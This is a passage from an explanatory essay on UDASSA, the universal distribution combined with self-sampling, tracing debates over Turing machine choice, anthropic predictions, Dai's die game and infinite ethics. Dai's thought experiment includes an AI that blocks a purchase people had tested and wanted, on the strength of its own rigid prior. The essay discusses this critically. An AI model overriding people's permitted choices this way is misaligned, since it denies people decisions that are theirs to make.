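In May 2005 Paddy Leahy objected to this solution, arguing that people can get any answer they like by picking the right measure. He suspected that if our universe were obviously complex, people would be writing papers in favour of "natural" measures that reward complexity. Considering all possible measures would not help, because that would require a measure over measures, and so on without end. Finney admitted that the case for the universal distribution was far from conclusive. But he denied that people favour it merely because of the world they live in, since mathematicians had invented it decades earlier as pure mathematics.

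This reply is only partly right. Ray Solomonoff, who devised an early version in the 1960s, wanted a general method of prediction, so the success of simple theories in our world was part of the motivation. A stronger reply is that no measure can keep giving more weight to more complex programs without limit, because its total must be finite, which leaves very little for sufficiently long programs. But a measure could still give more weight to programs of a billion bits than to shorter ones.

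Leahy (2005) then sharpened the objection. He noted that the white rabbit argument also assumes a measure, so it cannot be decisive against the idea that everything exists. But that idea was attractive mainly because it removes arbitrary choices from the definition of reality, and choosing a measure brings one back. In an example Finney had given, half of all whole numbers are even by the usual method of taking limits, but under the universal distribution the probability that a number is even is not 1/2. Finney did not know which answer was correct.

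### Which universal Turing machine?

Someone who accepts the universal distribution still has to choose a universal Turing machine. Standish claimed in November 1999 that there is no need to specify one, because any machine can imitate any other. His argument works for deciding which universes exist, but imitating another machine takes extra bits, which changes the universes' measures.

Müller gives the extreme example of a string of a million random bits, which has a measure of about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ on an ordinary machine. A second machine could be built to print this string if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise pass the remaining bits to the ordinary machine. The second machine is still universal, but it gives the string a measure of more than 1/2. The same trick could make a world full of white rabbits more likely than ours.

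Finney worried about ordinary probabilities too. If one machine makes a coin more likely to land heads and another makes tails more likely, they cannot both be right. But machines that can easily imitate each other rank worlds the same way when the differences in simplicity are large. If each of two machines needs at most 100 bits to imitate the other, a world that is more than 200 bits simpler than another on the first machine is also simpler on the second. Switching machines could therefore change the ranking when an exception adds 100 bits to a world's description, but not when a rabbit adds billions.

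*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends "natural" machines, those without extreme biases, and assumes that a short program can translate between any two of them. This excludes Müller's second machine but does not single out one machine as correct. *Law without law* (2017) picks an arbitrary machine and defines everything relative to it. Finney hoped that one machine would someday prove to be the obvious "unit UTM", with all others as variants of it, though he admitted this might sound unlikely.

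One could also average over all the machines. Mallah noted in 1999 that this would require a natural measure over machines, and suspected that one could be defined. Müller later tried to construct one from a random walk, in which each random bit turns the current machine into another that it can imitate. Biased machines should be hard to reach, because imitating them takes a long description, so the walk would spend little time on them. But Müller proved that the walk never settles into stable proportions, because it can continue forever along a chain of machines, each of which almost always imitates the next. He also argued that every other attempt would leave some ambiguity, because relabelling the output strings turns one candidate measure into another that is just as good. If he is right, UDASSA needs its choice of machine as an extra assumption.

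### Finney's eight predictions

In a post on 15 July 2005, Finney listed the choice of machine as one of the theory's problems. He weighed the problems against eight predictions, which he called "very powerful" for such a simple model.

UDASSA makes two predictions about simple laws. A relatively simple program should be able to express the laws of physics and the initial conditions, and no substantially simpler program should produce observers nearly as easily. The first would become doubtful if physicists needed ever longer laws to describe what they found. Finding such a simpler program would refute the second. Finney had already wondered in May 2005 whether our universe was as simple as it should be. Conway's Life, a cellular automaton with very short rules, can perform computations and might allow intelligence to evolve. Finney concluded that either our universe is much simpler than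 we think, or such simple universes cannot produce stable living beings.

He also predicted that the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for human beings to exist, because a larger universe requires longer addresses. The visible universe has roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ times the volume of our galaxy, which adds about 65 bits to an address. If one galaxy would have been enough for us, this seems to count against the prediction. But confining a universe to one galaxy might add more than 65 bits to the program, and nobody knows how small a universe with observers can be.

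Three predictions concern other observers. There should not be vastly more aliens than humans, future people than people alive today, or conscious animals than humans. Otherwise a random draw would probably have made you one of them. Astronomers could refute the prediction about aliens by finding enormous numbers of them, but only later generations could refute the one about future people. Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, suggested that UDASSA may weaken the prediction about future people, because a person in the middle of a crowded galactic empire is harder to locate than you are and so has less measure. Insects vastly outnumber people, so the prediction about animals fails if insects are conscious, unless their tiny brains reduce their measure enough to compensate or they are too unlike us to count.

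The last two predictions are about being an ordinary human. If it becomes possible to miniaturise or greatly speed up human minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves with one, unless such minds are numerous enough to make up for their lower measure. We should also almost never find ourselves in human observer-moments that have much less measure than typical ones, such as the moments of a million-year-old caveman. We are ordinary, as both predictions imply, but so does almost any theory on which we should expect to be typical. Asking miniaturised or sped-up minds what they are would not test the first prediction, because every such mind would report being one, however rare they were.

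## Why did Dai give UDASSA up, and what did later writers make of it?

Finney's predictions all depend on treating your present moment as a random draw, and Dai had already proposed a way to make decisions without such a draw. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) worried that nobody could say which beings belong in the draw. He imagined an unconscious machine built to promote social welfare by answering questions. The machine finds every copy of itself, across all worlds, that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would follow if all the copies gave it, then picks the answer with the best results. This method doesn't require working out which copy is which, and Dai thought conscious beings could decide the same way.

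Six years later he used this reasoning to argue against UDASSA. On 26 September 2007 he sent the list two posts, one against the ASSA and one against the universal distribution.

### The die game

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, asks you to imagine that a mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and imprisoned you in a computer simulation. He will support your family if you win a game. He throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and you guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically, so they give the same answer.

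We can treat the ten results as ten worlds of equal measure. The world where the die landed on 0 contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each. The ASSA therefore gives a probability of 0.91 that you are in the "0" world, since it holds 91 of the 100 copies. Yet if you guess "not 0", your family gets the money in nine worlds out of ten. Dai would guess "not 0", because the number of copies makes no difference to his family. He concluded that what matters is the measure of the outcomes you care about, not the measure of your own observer-moments. In his view, the ASSA seems plausible only because nobody has been able to copy minds, so the two measures have always risen and fallen together.

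Stathis Papaioannou, another list member, replied that the game is lopsided because the scientist copies you but not your family. The problem would change if he copied them too, or if the prize were something you would enjoy yourself. For example, if each copy that guesses correctly gets an ice cream, guessing "0" rewards 91 copies and guessing "not 0" rewards only nine, so 0.91 is a good guide.

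Finney asked what would happen if the copies ran for hours or days and grew into 91 different people. He found it compelling that you would then probably be one of the 91, but you would still ignore that probability and bet for your family's sake. If people would ignore the probability even when they accept it, then ignoring it in Dai's game is no evidence against it. Dai answered that if we end up ignoring the probability, there is no reason to bother with it.

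Finney was right that the game does not show the probability to be false. A probability of 0.91 leads to the wrong guess only if you act as though your guess alone earned the payment. In the "0" world, 91 copies earn one payment between them, so your share of the credit is 1/91. Guessing "0" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 of a payment, and guessing "not 0" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, which favours "not 0" by nine to one, as Dai wanted.

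The game therefore refutes the ASSA only as a direct guide to action. It does not refute Finney's use of the ASSA, which was to explain why he saw an orderly world. Dai wanted a stronger conclusion because he did not think the ASSA could explain observations without also guiding action. In 2001 he had told Mallah that anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory, since you might as well believe anything if it has no effect on what you do. On that view, there is no reason to keep a probability if you can always make decisions without it.

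### Aliens selling impossible boxes

In his second post, *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) objected to the choice of universal Turing machine and to the assumption that everything is computable. He had learned from a textbook by Hartley Rogers how small a part of mathematics computation is. He argued that if we can't rule out the existence of uncomputable structures, we need a measure that gives them some weight.

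His main example involved the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. No program could output a universe containing a device that does, so the universal distribution gives such a universe zero measure, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, had turned this into a story. Aliens claim that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem. Scientists test a free sample and find no fault. But an AI built on UDASSA to protect Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It assigns such boxes zero probability and concludes that the sample must have answered correctly by chance. Dai thought people would eventually believe the aliens, and that UDASSA therefore fails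 to capture what we mean by learning from experience.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that a finite mind could never tell an uncomputable device from a computable one that exceeds the mind's computing resources. He concluded that a correct account of induction should give the two the same probability. His colleague Moshe Looks added that the AI could still believe in a box that solves the problem for programs up to some length S.

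Dai calculated that the AI would give such a box a probability of only about 1/2ˢ, because the answers for all programs up to S bits contain about S bits of incompressible information. Even if people had established that the box worked up to length S, the AI would give only a 1/2¹⁰⁰ chance that it also worked for programs 100 bits longer. A human would be far more willing to extrapolate. Goertzel agreed, but blamed the use of program length to formalise induction, not the attempt to formalise it.

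Dai's story makes the AI look more foolish than it needs to be. Scientists can check the box's answer only by running the program until it stops or by proving that it never will. An ordinary program could do the same checks, and the universal distribution does not penalise it for being slow. The AI could therefore conclude that the box is an extremely fast ordinary computer, expect it to keep passing tests, and let people buy one. It would disagree with the buyers only about answers that nobody can yet check. Dai's calculation assumes that the box is right about every program up to length S, but no test could establish this, because some programs run forever without anyone being able to prove it.

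Finney sided with the AI. He wrote that anyone who really believes in the universal distribution should conclude that the aliens are cheating. He also saw no natural place to stop once a theory admits uncomputable things. He thought it would be absurd to hold that infinities up to Aleph-23, one step in an endless series of infinite sizes, are real but larger ones are mysticism. Nelson later counted it as an advantage that the theory rules out such boxes, because this is a falsifiable, if weak, prediction. But that only helps people who are prepared to drop the theory if the prediction fails, and Dai worried in 2007 that someone would build UDASSA into an AI that could not drop it.

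### Measure as caring

Dai first tried to replace the universal distribution. Giving the universal machine a device that solves the halting problem does not help, because the new machine cannot solve the harder halting problem for machines with that device. He proposed instead to measure an object by its shortest description in the language of a formal set theory. With an alphabet of n symbols, each description of length l adds 1/nˡ to the object's measure. Set theory can describe many things that no program can produce, including boxes that solve the halting problem.

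Finney asked whether this measure was well defined. A universal machine turns a program into an output mechanically, and he could not see what would do the same for a description in set theory. Dai had found another flaw himself. A device that could decide whether any statement of set theory is true would have no finite description in set theory, so its measure would be zero. He also had to choose between rival set theories, much as Finney had to choose a machine.

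By 2007 Dai thought he no longer needed a replacement. Without the ASSA there is no random draw, so there is no need for an objective measure to draw from. The weights on outcomes could instead express how much one cares about them. Dai later developed this approach into updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the plan with the best consequences under its original weighting of worlds, without first updating those weights on what it observes.

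In October 2007 Nelson tested the idea on three kinds of universe, all consistent with all observations so far. One follows the known laws of physics throughout. Another follows them until 1 November and then adopts new ones. The last is a cloud of gas in which a random fluctuation has briefly produced our surroundings. Nelson asked why we are so likely to live in the lawful universe. Dai answered that he lives in all three, but acts as if only the lawful one exists because he does not care much about such arbitrary universes.

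Nelson then asked whether caring was just another name for probability. Dai said they were almost the same, with two exceptions: the die game and a choice of fruit. Suppose your favorite outcome is an apple in universe A and an orange in universe B, followed by an orange in A and an apple in B, then apples in both, and finally oranges in both. You would then prefer an apple in A if B holds an orange, but an orange in A if B holds an apple. Standard decision theory doesn't allow this, because it values the outcomes in A and B separately and then adds those values, weighted by probability. Dai saw nothing irrational in wanting variety if both universes exist.

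Treating measure as caring removes the need to find the one correct universal machine. But it also gives up what made UDASSA attractive, an explanation of why you don't find yourself in a lawless world. Not caring about such worlds is only a reason to ignore them when you plan. Dai questioned whether this needed explaining, since someone always wins the lottery and we don't look for a special reason why it was that person. He admitted that this answer did not satisfy him either.

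### What will I experience next?

From the start, Finney noticed a gap in UDASSA's account of experience. In January 1999 he asked what it would be like for his measure to rise and fall, and he was also thinking about death. His measure would shrink over time, and he could not work out what he should expect to experience as a result.

Dai reminded him that nobody can feel their measure, and said that what to expect depends on whether you keep the idea that consciousness flows forward. If you give it up, you should expect to experience exactly what you are experiencing now. If you keep it, you have to say what happens to the stream. Most streams may end, in which case you should expect to experience nothing, or they may somehow merge and continue, in which case you should expect immortality. Dai preferred to give up the flow because that was simplest.

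In 2011, Paul Christiano independently arrived at much the same theory as Dai and Finney, and then wrote about it under the name UDASSA. He thought it had serious shortcomings but was the only theory of its kind he would feel comfortable using for a real decision. He argued that human brains can't weigh up universes full of copies but can weigh up gambles, such as a 50% chance of staying yourself and a 50% chance of becoming your copy. He hoped that a probability distribution over all experiences would let people treat choices about copies as gambles.

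Dai replied that UDASSA does not provide gambles of this kind. Suppose someone copies you, and then copies the copy. You might expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2, because the first copying made two of you, or 1/3, because there are now three. UDASSA gives each of the three people a measure, but it has no rule for which of them continues your present moment. Strictly speaking, Dai said, it does not include the ideas of "remaining me" or "becoming my copy".

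The physicist Markus Müller's theory, algorithmic idealism, starts from the step that UDASSA leaves out, the one from one observer state to the next. *Law without law* postulates that to have a first-person perspective is to be in some observer state, and that being in one state now gives a definite chance of being in another next. "Now" and "next" refer to the observer's perspective, not to any clock. In the simplest version, the bit model, a state is a string of bits and each step adds a 0 or a 1. The odds of 0 against 1 are the ratio of the algorithmic probabilities of the two longer strings. If the string ending in 0 has three times the algorithmic probability of the one ending in 1, the odds are three to one that 0 comes next.

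The theory thus gives odds for what you will see next without counting bodies or deciding which one is the original. However, states in the simple bit model only get longer, so its observers, unlike real people, never forget anything. Müller's general postulates do allow for forgetting.

The most recent version of the theory appeared in *Foundations of Physics*. Sienicki (2024) assessed an earlier version in *Algorithmic Idealism I* and revised the assessment in August 2026. By then Müller had also examined the theory in a paper with Kelvin McQueen, written as an adversarial collaboration between people who disagree. Sienicki's revised verdict is more modest. The strongest mathematical results hold only for the bit model, and whether the theory is true of our world remains open.

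### Arrows, door numbers and obelisks

Other critics objected to what UDASSA seems to recommend. In October 2007 Nelson passed on an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a shorter program for locating you gives you more measure, you might spend your money on a unique arrow that points at you. Nelson was troubled that this advice applies today, whereas some forms of utilitarianism may go wrong only in hypothetical future situations.

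Dai no longer believed in UDASSA but did not think this example especially damaging. He said the theory might imply that, other things being equal, you should want such an arrow, but that the money might do more good elsewhere. He added that nobody knows how much measure an arrow would add. By UDASSA's formula, an arrow that saved ten bits would multiply your measure by about 1,000, but it might well save none, because the program would have to recognise the arrow in raw physics.

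In 2011 Dai described a less fanciful case, in which you live in a simulation on a computer two atoms thick. Its operator offers either to move you to a computer one atom thick or to toss a coin and shut you down if it lands on tails. Each option halves your measure, so under UDASSA they seem equally bad. Dai doubted that anyone would really be indifferent. He was still undecided about whether measure is how much a moment exists or only how much one cares about it, but he noted that caring does not have to follow the universal distribution exactly.

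In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what UDASSA implies for people in identical situations. Suppose you wake once in Room 1 and once in Room 2. Each time, you don't remember the other waking and can't tell which room you are in. If Room 1 is easier to specify, you might have a 75% chance of being there. You should then accept a bet that wins $30 in Room 1 and loses $70 in Room 2, because it is worth $5 on average (0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70). But you accept in both rooms, so you are certain to lose $40 overall. Carlsmith could not believe that the number on a door matters in this way.

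He also doubted that anyone knows what UDASSA implies, because nobody knows the shortest locating program. Even in the die game, the answer depends on how that program works. If it goes straight to a position in space, each of the 91 copies counts in full and the probability of "0" is 0.91. If it first finds your world and then picks one of your copies at random, the 91 copies share the measure of one copy, and the probability is 0.1. Carlsmith was open to the universal distribution as a model of ideal reasoning, but concluded that using it to work out who and where you are is guesswork. He granted that it can handle infinitely many observers, which its main rivals struggle to do.

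That ability attracted people who work on infinite ethics, the question of how to compare outcomes when a universe contains infinitely many people. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith (2022) described a view he had heard in the San Francisco Bay Area, in which a person's moral weight depends on how easily a universal machine can specify their location. The sum of everyone's happiness can then be finite even if there are infinitely many people.

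Carlsmith illustrated the view with an infinite row of numbered rooms. The weights he chose add up to infinity, but his objection also works with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose the people in the first four rooms each have a happiness of +1 and everyone else has −1. The four happy people contribute 15/16 and the infinitely many unhappy people only −1/16, so this is a good world under the view. The view also implies that it is worth making large sacrifices to move happy people to rooms with lower numbers, even though they would notice no benefit. And the sum can still be infinite if happiness grows along the row as fast as the weights shrink. Christiano suggested that a single moment of experience can hold only so much pleasure, but Carlsmith thought this looked like dodging the problem.

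The AI safety researcher David Matolcsi takes up the same question in a recent series of posts, which begins with *Probabilities are not the right concept* and draws on Dai, Christiano and Carlsmith. Matolcsi was impressed by how UDASSA handles Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from drifting particles long after the stars have died. If the universe lasts forever, they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, so it seems that you are probably one. Under UDASSA, locating one by its position in time takes an enormous number of bits. A reader pointed out that it takes fewer bits to locate your ordinary brain and then specify the first chance copy of it. If specifying the copy takes 20 extra bits, Boltzmann brains have about a millionth of your measure. Matolcsi accepted the correction and judged that a millionth was still small enough to ignore.

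A larger version of Nelson's arrow put Matolcsi off. Civilisations that wanted more measure would compete to build the biggest golden obelisk in the universe, since "the people with the biggest obelisk" is a short description. They could also print the program for a happier universe all over the galaxies, which would make that universe easier to specify and so give it more measure. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi therefore treats the weights as a personal choice, as Dai had, and keeps the option of ignoring obelisks.

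Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his care to worlds that stand out for their mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to worlds that stand out in other ways, such as being the most dramatic or the most beautiful. But our world does not look especially dramatic, and nobody knows how to help those other worlds from here. Allowing for this, Matolcsi estimates that about 99% of the good he can do is in mathematically simple worlds, though he admits that the numbers are more or less made up.
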